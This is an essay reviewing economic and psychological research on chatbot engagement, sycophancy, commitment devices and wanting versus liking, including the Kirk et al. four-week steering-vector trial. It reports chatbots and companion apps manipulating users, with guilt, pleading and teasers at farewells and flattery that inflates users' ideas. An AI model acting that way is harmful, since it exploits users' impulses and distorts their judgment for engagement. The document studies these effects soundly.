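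Using a chatbot more over time needn't be bad for the user. A person who has learned how to phrase requests, and whose chatbot remembers their projects, gets more out of each hour than a beginner does. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief, makes this point about social media, where a habit may reflect learning or investment. We would therefore expect chatbot use to rise among satisfied users as well as hooked ones.

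In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, the economists Gruber and Köszegi tested whether smokers plan ahead, using monthly data on smokers' behavior in American states that had passed a cigarette tax increase but not yet put it into force. The smokers behaved as forward-looking people would, which fits Becker and Murphy's account. But smokers also underestimate how hard it will be to quit and look for devices to help them do it, which people already following their own best plan wouldn't need. Gruber and Köszegi therefore kept the account's assumptions of habit and foresight and added present bias.

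Their model also implies that smokers look ahead, but it leads to the opposite conclusion about policy. If smokers are following their own best plans, the government should tax cigarettes only for the harm smoking does to others. Gruber explains in *Smoking Internalities* that this harm is fairly small in money terms. Smokers cost public health insurance more, but many pay into Social Security all their lives and die before collecting much. On that basis, the best tax might have been lower than the 1995 tax. If smokers have present bias, they also harm their later selves, and economists call these harms internalities. Counting them raises the best tax by at least a dollar a pack, according to *Is Addiction Rational?*.

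A company cannot tell from data on use and prices alone whether its heaviest users approve of how much they use its chatbot. Subscribers who chat more every month, and cut back as soon as they hear that the price will rise, may be following a plan they approve of or struggling with a habit they do not want.

### Choosing a shorter menu

It helps to watch a different choice, one that people make beforehand about which options they will have later. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, built a model around it. In standard theory a menu is as good as the best thing on it, so an extra option can't hurt, because a person can always ignore it. Gul and Pesendorfer's person strictly prefers some menus with an option missing. Each option has a considered value, u, and a pull at the moment of choice, v, and

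value of a menu = highest (u + v) on the menu − highest v on the menu

The person picks whatever has the highest total of u and v. The subtraction makes them pay for any temptation they resist.

Suppose a user decides on Sunday which chatbots to have available for the week. A candid chatbot has a considered value of 6 and no pull. A flattering one has a considered value of 3 and a pull that is either strong (5) or mild (2).

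| Menu for the week | If the flattering chatbot's pull is strong | If its pull is mild |
|---|---|---|
| Candid only | 6 | 6 |
| Flattering only | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 3 (the user picks the flattering one) | 4 (the user picks the candid one but spends 2 on resisting) |

In both columns, the user does best when only the candid chatbot is available. The mild case is more surprising. The user never opens the flattering chatbot, so a company would see nothing wrong in its logs, but the user would still be better off if that chatbot weren't available.

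Choosing the shorter menu on Sunday is itself a revealed preference in Samuelson's sense, because the person could have had both chatbots and took only one, perhaps at a price. An economist who accepts the midnight choice as evidence can't dismiss the Sunday choice as mere talk. The user is the one rejecting flattery, so the objection that critics know too little about other people's lives doesn't apply. But the same person has made two conflicting choices, and the principle of respecting people's choices doesn't settle which should prevail.

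People may restrict their own choices for reasons other than a self-control problem. They may want to avoid the trouble of deciding or do what an experimenter seems to expect, or they may misunderstand the offer. *Who Chooses Commitment?*, by Carrera, Royer and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,248 people that offered contracts for going to the gym more often. Many signed, and they exercised more, but some of the demand came from mistaken beliefs and from noise in how people valued the contracts. A single signature is poor evidence of a self-control problem. The evidence is more convincing when people keep a restriction in place for weeks, give something up for it, and say they want to cut down.

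### Phone users who set their own limits

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song looked for all of this in a social media experiment. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not mention phone use, and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

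Some participants, chosen at random, could use a commitment device, which is a restriction people place on their own later choices. They could set a daily limit for any app on their phone, and any change to a limit took effect only the next day, so that nobody could raise it on impulse. When they reached a limit, some could get more time immediately, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and the rest could not get more time.

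The economists neither required nor paid people to set limits, but 89% set one tight enough to matter, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks of the study. Over 12 weeks, people with access to limits used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than people without, a fall of 16%. About half of that time went to other apps on the phone. Keeping to their chosen limits would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day. They fell short mainly because they gave themselves extra time when they reached a limit, so even with limits in place, they still used the apps more than they had planned.

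Participants would also give up $4.20 on average to keep the limits for three more weeks, and 20% would give up more than $10. These answers had consequences for only a small random fraction of participants, but people who valued the limits more also tended to show other signs of a self-control problem, setting tighter limits and scoring higher on a questionnaire about phone addiction.

To study habit, Allcott and colleagues paid another randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, so a good deal of ordinary scrolling was worth less than $2.50 an hour to the people doing it. In the three weeks after the payments ended, the group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. The participants had predicted that the reduction would outlast the payments.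 They learned about the payments three weeks ahead and could have prepared by cutting down early, but they cut down only about 12% as much as the economists' model implies for someone who takes full account of habit.

The economists then estimated that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, a 31% reduction, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than double the measured effect of the limits, because in the model, use driven by temptation also builds a habit that increases later use. For example, if temptation adds 20 minutes a day and each extra minute of regular use makes people want another half-minute, the total increase is 20 + 10 + 5 + …, which approaches 40 minutes. The 31% estimate therefore depends on the model's structure as well as on the experiment. It also describes people who volunteered for a study early in the pandemic, and whom the surveys guided step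 by step in setting limits to match the use they had called ideal.

That guidance probably mattered. In *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing* (Acland and Chow, 2025), only about a quarter of players used the tools they were offered for limiting their own play. According to the 2026 brief, few people use the limits built into their phones, partly because they are buried in settings menus. Take-up depends so much on presentation that neither 89% nor 25% measures how many people want help.

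The effect of self-control problems also varies widely around the average. *Digital addiction* estimates that they add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Even a person who wishes they used Instagram less may be better off having it. The paper puts the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across American social media users, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

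### Chatbot users who stop

There appears to be no published experiment that offers chatbot users limits of this kind. The closest is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a trial that paid people to stop using AI assistants. It recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to give up AI assistants. A browser extension blocked the assistants for 14 days for about half of them and for one day for the rest. An earlier 28-day trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not show what changes when people stop.

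After the longer break, people were slightly less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and reported seeing others in person more often. Some had asked family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Two weeks after the block ended, the people who had taken the break reported spending less time with AI than the comparison group, by 0.43 standard deviations. This resembles the lasting reduction among the phone users, but the ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference between the groups in messages or time. The records may be too few and too variable to reveal a modest change. People who have just earned $80 for abstaining may also feel they should report using AI less.

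The trial therefore offers some evidence about habit but none about self-control. The researchers imposed the restriction and paid for it, so no participant showed a wish to be restricted. Being less lonely is a benefit, but participants were not given a further choice that could show whether they thought it was worth losing ChatGPT.

Two studies of students come closer to showing a conflict between what people plan and what they do. *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, from Knowledge at Wharton, describes a trial in which more than 200 chess club members trained with an AI tutor for three months. All of them got automatic tips, and half could also ask for help at any time, including for the best next move. These students asked sparingly at first. By the end they were asking for the best move every three or four turns, although they said in interviews that they knew it would hurt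 their learning. Their performance improved by 30%, compared with 64% for students who got only the automatic tips. A company tracking requests would have seen engagement grow week after week.

*Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (Padiyath, Shen and Ericson, 2026) describes a programming course in which 217 students wrote contracts setting their own rules for using AI, such as trying a problem for half an hour before asking. Nothing enforced the rules. Of the 185 students who completed the final questionnaire, 58% said the exercise had changed how they thought about AI, but 21 students reported abandoning rules they valued, often because of a deadline. Another 23 had forgotten about the contract between check-ins. One student suggested adding a screen limit for AI, which would help enforce such rules.

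People sometimes have good reason to break such a rule. A student who turns to ChatGPT the night before a deadline, for example, may be responding sensibly to something they had not foreseen. This is a difficulty for every commitment device, because a limit that nobody can lift will sometimes stop people from doing what they have good reason to do, while one they can lift instantly may not restrain them at all. The waiting periods in the phone experiment were an attempt at a compromise. If temptation fades within minutes, a person who has to wait for extra phone time can decide after it has faded, and can still have the time if they want it.

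### What the phone results leave out

Chatbots differ from social media in ways that could make self-control problems either smaller or larger. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity. People who rely on a tool for work would lose more from a daily cap and may have less reason to want one. People can also stay on social media partly because their friends do, even if all of them would prefer to leave. A chatbot is just as useful to someone whose friends have stopped using it. In that respect, regular use of a chatbot is better evidence of what a person wants than regular use of Instagram.

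The larger problem is that a time limit controls how much people use a chatbot, while sycophancy is about what it tells them. A person may be content with an hour a day but want less praise during it. The 2026 brief suggests a more useful distinction between addictive features, which people use in the moment but would prefer not to have if they chose in advance, and merely engaging ones, which they would choose at both times. Flattery could be either, and a company could find out which by letting users choose on Sunday between a candid and a flattering version for the coming week, then comparing those choices with what they pick in the middle of a conversation.

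Some Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study already make a choice like this by giving ChatGPT custom instructions to be less sycophantic. These instructions are a mild commitment device, because the user writes them in a calm moment to govern later conversations. But writing them takes almost no effort and deleting them takes seconds, so they are weaker evidence than a limit that someone pays to keep.

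Even a well-designed offer would miss some of the people whom flattery affects most. In all these models, people who ask for a lock know what tempts them. The phone users knew they scrolled too much, and the chess players knew how the button was affecting their game. But many participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues thought the chatbot that took their side was objective. On Sunday they would have no reason to lock that chatbot out, and they might well choose it for its honesty.

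## Can engagement rise while users get less of what they want?

Companies rarely see users set limits for themselves in advance, but they always see how long sessions last. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of what a company can learn from session length. The company in their model wants to make users better off but can observe only how much they use the product, so it keeps whatever changes lengthen their sessions. Any harm comes from misreading users rather than from exploiting them.

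### Two selves and a stream of items

The model describes a person going through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. Models of present bias have one person weighing the same day differently at different times. Kleinberg and colleagues instead divide the person into two selves. The forward-looking self considers the whole visit, and the model treats its preferences as what the person really wants. The impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of it. Four quantities determine what happens:

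- v is the average value of an item to the forward-looking self, for as long as that self is interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could do in the time one item takes.
- q, the span, is the probability after each item that the forward-looking self still has something to gain from another.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the person takes the next one without considering whether to leave.

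A visit has two phases. In the first, the forward-looking self is still interested and gains v − W per item. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, the forward-looking self has had enough, but the person can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which brings nothing and costs W. Adding the phases together gives

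expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the forward-looking self doesn't start the visit, and the session length is zero.

Suppose W is 1 and v is 1.4, so that each item in the first phase leaves the person 0.4 better off.

| Version of the product | q | p | Session length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
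| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 1 |
| Longer span | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 2/3 | 7 | 0 |

If the company tested the second and third versions against the original, sessions would lengthen from 5 items to 6 in both tests, even though one version halves the user's benefit and the other raises it by a fifth. The company couldn't tell from session length which version was better for users. A more detailed signal may have the same problem. For Meta's AI characters, Nie and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, and used its predictions to help select replies for training. A user may continue because they still have something to gain or because the last reply hooked them.

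In the last row of the table, the benefit has fallen to zero, and the user quits if p rises any further. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the company ends up at this point if it can change only moreishness and maximises session length, because sessions keep getting longer as p rises until the user quits. The company sees engagement climb steadily and then drop to nothing when the user goes "cold turkey". With many different users, the drop would be more gradual, because they would reach their limits at different points.

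### When longer sessions are good for users

Moreishness isn't always bad, because the features that hook people may also be ones they value. Suppose that v rises steadily with p, from 1.4 when p is 0 to 1.8 when p is 0.5, and continues to rise at the same rate. The benefit to users then rises from 2 to 3 as sessions lengthen from 5 items to 6. It falls after that, reaching zero when p is about 0.84 and sessions last about 10 items. A company that stopped lengthening sessions at 6 items would have left its users better off, but it couldn't tell from session lengths alone that it should stop there.

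Session length can also mislead a company when p is zero and users have no self-control problem. If v drops from 1.4 to 1.2 while q rises from 0.8 to 0.875, sessions lengthen from 5 items to 8, but the benefit falls from 2 to 1.6. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot equivalent would be an answer spread over several replies. They prove that if the content with the longest sessions isn't the content with the greatest benefit, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has about the same value per item, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit.

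### What a return visit shows

In this model, the forward-looking self decides whether to visit, so coming back shows only that the person does not expect a negative benefit. That gives only limited support to OpenAI's argument that people who keep coming back must find ChatGPT useful. The user in the example returns whether the benefit is 2 or 1, so a company could halve the benefit without losing any visits.

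Counting visitors across a large population is more informative because people have different alternatives. Suppose half of users have a W of 1 and half have a W of 1.2. Both groups use the original version. When p rises to 0.5, the second group's benefit falls from 1 to −0.2 and they leave. The average session rises from 5 items to 6 among those who remain, but falls from 5 to 3 across everyone. If the company raises q to 5/6 instead, both groups stay. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that companies look at how many people visit as well as how long they stay. Meta does something similar by reporting breadth of use alongside depth. By this reasoning, the seven releases that raised both are better news for users than if they had raised only depth.

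But this makes HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, harder to explain. Employees said HH made people more likely to come back daily, whereas in this theoretical model greater moreishness can only make people less likely to return. Either HH gave test users more of what they wanted, or something the theory leaves out brought them back.

One possibility is that users misjudge what a visit is worth to them. The model doesn't require them to know p or q, but they must estimate this value correctly, accounting for the time their impulsive self will waste. Suppose someone believes p is 0.5 when it is really 0.75. They expect a benefit of 1 but lose 1, and they will keep returning until they notice. Experience should eventually correct such mistakes, but people who repeatedly underestimate their own impulses may take a long time to learn.

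Habit is another possibility, which Kleinberg and colleagues leave to future work. If past use makes staying away unpleasant, people may return to avoid the discomfort, even if they wish they had never started. Use could also give people more reason to return by making the rest of their lives less rewarding. In the earlier three-week trial, people with a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their social contact than people with a neutral one. If a chatbot reduced W from 1 to 0.8 in this way, the benefit of the more moreish version would rise from 1 to 2.2, although the chatbot itself was no better.

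Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, object that the original model makes returning all-or-nothing. In their version, each past visit raises the rate at which a person comes back, in two ways:

rate of visits = base rate + sum over past visits of (a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here s is the time since a past visit, a₁ is the number of further visits the past visit triggers through moreishness, and a₂ is the number it triggers through usefulness. The betas are the rates at which the two effects fade. Agarwal and colleagues assume that moreishness fades faster. For example, if the effect of moreishness halves every day, less than 1% of it is left after a week, while if the effect of usefulness halves every two weeks, about 70% is left. They show that a company could in principle use the timing of visits to tell the two effects apart, and they do so successfully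 with simulated users.

This is a reason to measure retention over months rather than days, but the method assumes that habits fade quickly. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction. Their equation would count a slowly fading habit as usefulness, and the company would mistake its most dependent users for its most satisfied ones.

### How well the model fits chatbots

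The model was designed for feeds that supply new items automatically. Chatbot users have to write something each turn, which gives them a chance to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly argue that having to pick the next video on a video site interrupts impulsive watching, although the previews on the screen can restart it. A question or an offer at the end of a chatbot's reply could have the same effect as those previews.

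For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 farewells to each of six companion apps to study what happens when users try to leave. Five of the apps responded to 37% of the farewells with guilt, pleading, a teaser or some other attempt to keep the user talking. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

The researchers then asked 1,161 people to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Those who got an ordinary goodbye back went on to send an average of 0.23 messages, compared with 3.60 for those whose companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,160 others, this teaser made people more curious than the ordinary goodbye did, but it did not increase how much they expected to enjoy continuing.

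This is close to a direct test of moreishness, since the extra messages came after people had said they were leaving. But the researchers had told them to say goodbye, so some may not have been ready to stop. Curiosity about what the companion had to say could also be a new interest that the forward-looking self shares. Across the five tactics tested, about three-quarters of a sample of people who kept writing said again that they meant to leave, which suggests that most were not simply enjoying a longer chat.

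The teaser did not produce the backlash that the model predicts for very moreish products. In a separate study, people who read it in an imagined exchange were no more inclined to stop using the app than people who read a neutral goodbye. Clinging or restraining replies made people much more inclined to stop. Perhaps the teaser didn't bother people because it kept them for only about 80 seconds longer. A company that tried all these tactics and dropped the ones that annoyed users would be left with the teaser.

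The model omits flattery's effect on users' beliefs about what the product is worth. Suppose someone developing a business idea thinks each exchange with a chatbot is worth 1.4 because the chatbot keeps praising the plan. Each exchange is really worth 0.9, less than the 1 they could get from doing something else. With q at 0.8 and p at 0, they expect a benefit of 2 from each visit but lose 0.5. They have no impulse to resist, so a time limit would not help. Flattery can also raise v itself, if a person would value the encouragement even after learning that the chatbot gives it to everyone.

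Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, found extreme examples of chatbots inflating the value of users and their ideas. They analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had. The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages, in one case describing an insight as the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". Conversations tended to continue for longer after such messages. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages.

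These are correlations among people selected because something went wrong, and users who were already absorbed may have prompted such replies. Even if the messages prolonged the conversations, we could not tell from the logs whether the messages hooked people or convinced them that they were doing important work.

Flattery also affects which chatbot people choose, whereas the model deals only with how long they stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model the choice between items, which they describe by enrichment (the value a person genuinely wants) and temptation (immediate appeal):

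score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

They assume that λ (lambda), the weight on enrichment, is higher when people rate something than when they choose it, because rating involves more reflection. Suppose a candid chatbot has an enrichment of 6 and a temptation of 0, while a flattering one has an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 5. Someone with a λ of 0.4 when choosing scores the candid one 2.4 and the flattering one 4.2, and opens the flattering one. With a λ of 0.7 when rating, the same person scores them 4.2 and 3.6, and rates the candid one higher. A company could use this disagreement to detect temptation. For personal advice, however, people in the earlier experiments also gave agreeable replies higher ratings for quality. If flattery distorts ratings as well as choices, the two may agree, and the company would then miss the temptation.

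Offering only the enriching option may not help either. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

### The cost of steering a system

Users can also try to change what a system offers them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, uses a related model to calculate how far ahead users would have to look to make this worthwhile. In the model, a user's forward-looking self decides whether to accept what the system offers, and their impulsive self determines how long they then stay. The system maximises engagement and uses each acceptance or refusal to infer what kind of user they are. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot with an affirming mode that keeps people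 talking but delays their progress.

Suppose the affirming mode is worth 8 to a user each time and a more challenging mode is worth 10. Everyone talks for longer in the affirming mode, and enough other users really do prefer it that the system offers it by default. The user can refuse it, get nothing that time, and receive the challenging mode from then on. Over four interactions, accepting yields 32 and refusing yields 30. Over six, accepting yields 48 and refusing yields 50. Refusing is worthwhile only for someone who looks more than five interactions ahead. In general, the number of interactions must exceed

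value of the better option ÷ (value of the better option − value of the tempting one)

If the affirming mode were worth 9.5, the user would have to look more than 20 interactions ahead to have reason to refuse it, though they would also lose less by accepting it. Users who don't look far enough ahead accept the affirming mode every time, and the system keeps offering it. This threshold applies when users with the same preference are too small a group to change the default by refusing occasionally.

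An easy way to object reduces the burden on users. Suppose pressing a button to show disinterest takes 1 unit of effort, and people stay twice as long in the affirming mode as in the challenging one. The threshold then falls from 5 interactions to 3.5, because users can signal what they want without always refusing what they are offered. Custom instructions asking for less praise are a more explicit signal of the same kind.

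Shirali assumes that users know what each option is worth to them and that the system correctly interprets their behaviour. Both assumptions are optimistic when applied to flattery. Even a user who recognises flattery may ask for less praise and then chat for just as long as before. A company that selects replies by whether users keep chatting will learn from the continued chatting and ignore the request.

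## Do users go on wanting a chatbot that they like less?

Psychologists who study addiction have found that what people want can diverge from what they like over months or years. If this happened with chatbots, users would return as often as ever while enjoying each conversation less. In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute looked for this pattern in a trial where about 2,000 people talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks.

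### Why psychologists separate wanting from liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, made rewards pleasant. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe the experiments that changed their minds. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as babies do, so researchers can judge whether rats like a food separately from whether they seek it. Drugs that block dopamine did not dull the rats' reaction to sugar. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate or drank voluntarily, yet they still licked their lips when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without any sign that they enjoyed it more.

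Evidence from humans supports the same conclusion. People with Parkinson's disease have too little dopamine, and some become apathetic, but they rate milkshakes as highly as other people do. Some medicines for the disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which can turn into compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

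In their 1993 theory of addiction, Robinson and Berridge proposed that repeated and intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system of some vulnerable people react more strongly to the drug and to things associated with it, such as the place where they usually take it. This change, which they call incentive sensitisation, strengthens wanting but not liking. It can persist for years after the last dose, which would explain why people relapse long after their withdrawal symptoms have gone. Many users never develop it. Of those who try heroin, 25–40% become addicted.

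The theory does not require liking to fall. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame for the belief that liking must fall, because a graph in their 1993 paper showed it falling. If the theory applied to chatbots, steady ratings of how much users like a chatbot would not rule out a growing compulsion to use it.

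Wanting also has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech, and Berridge and Robinson often put it in quotation marks to show this. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that ordinary wanting has a goal the person could state, whereas "wanting" is an urge that depends more on cues than on goals. Someone who opens a chatbot to fix a formula wants something in the ordinary sense, while someone who opens it because they saw the icon may be feeling the other kind.

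### From drugs to phones

Robinson and Berridge meant their theory to explain drug addiction. They now think it may also apply to some people with behavioural addictions, because brain scans of compulsive gamblers and binge eaters show unusually strong reactions to gambling and food cues. Most phone and chatbot users have no such disorder, and there is less evidence that the theory applies to them.

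File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"*, surveyed 749 people in Hungary about four kinds of substance and ten activities, including social media. Participants imagined being about to indulge in whatever they felt they had overdone in the past year. They rated how good it would feel (liking) and how much willpower they would need to resist (wanting). Wanting was higher among people with more frequent or more serious use, but liking was not. This fits the theory, but the survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show that anyone's wanting grew. The measure of wanting is also debatable, because someone who has resolved to cut down may report needing more willpower without feeling a stronger urge. File and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be able to tell their own wanting from their liking, which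 is a more basic problem.

Researchers can get round this by measuring reactions instead of asking about them. In *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, Wadsley and Ihssen (2022) had 411 young adults press keys that seemed to move them towards or away from app logos on a screen. Social media logos drew a stronger approach reaction than logos for apps such as Maps and Weather. People with a stronger reaction checked social media more often but did not report more problematic use. An automatic pull towards a familiar app seems to be common and mostly harmless. Problematic use was associated with the urges that people reported feeling, which suggests that asking them is useful. Wadsley and Ihssen note that researchers still dispute whether social media addiction is a disorder.

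### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied relationship-seeking AI, which acts like a friend or companion. Such a model jokes, displays emotion, claims experiences of its own and shows personal investment in the user. The team wanted to vary this behaviour in small, controlled steps. They used about 16,000 paired replies, one relationship-seeking and one not, to find a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, that made the first kind of reply more likely. They then added a multiple of this pattern, called a steering vector, as the model processed each conversation:

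steered activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

The team set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, from coldest and most formal to most relationship-seeking. At 0 the model behaves as usual. They steered the model instead of giving it written instructions because, in simulated conversations, a user could largely undo the instructions by asking the model to change its manner, while the steered versions hardly changed.

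The team recruited 2,028 UK adults, representative of the population in age, gender and race, and randomly assigned each to one of the five versions. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned half of them to discuss their emotional lives and half to debate government policy. They gave half the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations, which made little difference to most results. In a companion study, 1,506 other people had a single session with one of the versions and answered more questions about a month later.

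The table compares people who had either relationship-seeking version (λ above 0) with people who had either relationship-avoiding version (λ below 0). All ratings range from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Average difference | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (negligible) | No clear change |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with more relationship-seeking |
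| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with more relationship-seeking |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

Participants also liked the relationship-seeking versions 5.4 points more on average. These differences are good evidence of cause and effect because participants were randomly assigned to versions.

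The relationship-seeking versions became modestly less appealing. Their engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. Ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19 points per session, which accounts for slightly more than half of the reduction in the gap between the two. People still found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging at the end of the month. A company that relied on first conversations would therefore pick the same version as one that waited a month, but it would overestimate that version's advantage almost threefold.

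Appeal, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a λ of about 0.5. The most relationship-seeking version put people off somewhat. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 existing models and estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like their Llama at a λ of 0.28, already near the peak.

People felt a little better after talking to a relationship-seeking version than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, but the difference also shrank over the month. The two groups ended with about the same combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being, and the margin of error rules out a difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. On loneliness and social connection they differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups used a chatbot, so these results don't show whether using one is better than using none. The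 topic of conversation had a slightly larger effect. People who discussed their emotional lives ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who debated policy, although they had found their first conversations more engaging.

The steering vector increased sycophancy as well as relationship-seeking. On a standard test, Llama's sycophancy score rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trial therefore can't show whether people were tiring of friendliness, flattery or both. In the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots, by contrast, people felt increasingly understood. People may tire of flattery more slowly than of simulated friendship, or the results may differ because the trials used different models and tasks.

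### The 23% who liked it less and missed it more

Averages can hide participants whose responses change in opposite directions, so Kirk and colleagues estimated trends for each participant. They used ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was to measure liking, and sadness at the end of the week to measure wanting. They sorted people by whether each trend went up or down.

| | Sadness rose | Sadness fell |
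|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues see signs of dependency forming in the 23.0% of participants whose liking fell as their sadness rose. But liking fell for 41% of participants and sadness rose for 68%, so if the two trends were independent, about 28% would show both. The actual figure is lower, which means wanting and liking tended to move together, as they normally do. This grouping also uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose ratings barely moved counts the same as someone whose ratings moved a lot.

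The comparison between versions is more informative, because it rests on random assignment. Kirk and colleagues express it as a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk in the exposed group − risk in the comparison group)

They estimate that for every 23 people who get a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show the dependency pattern. The difference is about 4 percentage points, roughly 25% against 21%, and is only just distinguishable from chance. When people who discussed their emotional lives with a relationship-seeking version are compared with people who debated policy with a colder chatbot, the estimate is one more person for every 11, and the evidence is stronger.

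Some of this difference would appear even if relationship-seeking had no effect on wanting. Sadness rose in every group, while ratings of the relationship-seeking versions drifted down and ratings of the others drifted up. More people with the relationship-seeking versions would therefore like their chatbot less while reporting more sadness, simply because the novelty had worn off. The figure of one in 23 is best taken as a rough estimate of how often the two occur together, and it does not show that anyone was becoming addicted.

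### Whether sadness is wanting

Kirk and colleagues measure wanting by agreement with one sentence, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". People are often sad to lose something they enjoy, so the answer may partly reflect liking. This sadness also resembles the distress of withdrawal, which Robinson and Berridge distinguish from wanting. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a study that followed users of AI companions over time, measures wanting and withdrawal distress separately, with one item on "an urge to use my AI companion more and more" and another on whether the person would feel bad without it.

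The timing of the sadness is another reason for doubt. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. They were also losing a month-long routine and a source of income, which may be why sadness rose even among those with the colder versions.

The team also used a measure that did not rely on self-reported feelings. At the end, participants could leave immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. They had reported more sadness than those who left immediately (66 points compared with 36), so the sadness ratings seem to reflect some real attachment. But people with relationship-seeking versions were no more likely overall to say goodbye than people with relationship-avoiding ones. The rate was highest at a moderate λ and rose again for the coldest version, where 16% of those who said goodbye felt more negative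 towards the chatbot afterwards.

The best evidence that relationship-seeking AI increases wanting is how likely people said they were to seek AI companionship, because the question is about the future and the analysis accounts for their answers before the trial. But this is wanting in the ordinary sense, a plan that people could describe and might endorse. Kirk and colleagues found no such effect a month after a single session, and they suggest that it takes repeated exposure. That may be right, but people in the four-week trial answered on the day of their last conversation, while the others had gone a month without one. An effect that fades within weeks would produce the same result.

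### Friendships also lose their novelty

People who have been friends for years are often less excited to see each other than they were at first, but would miss each other more. Kirk and colleagues raise this objection, and reply that people in a healthy friendship understand each other better over time and benefit from the relationship, while their participants felt less understood as the weeks passed and were no better off.

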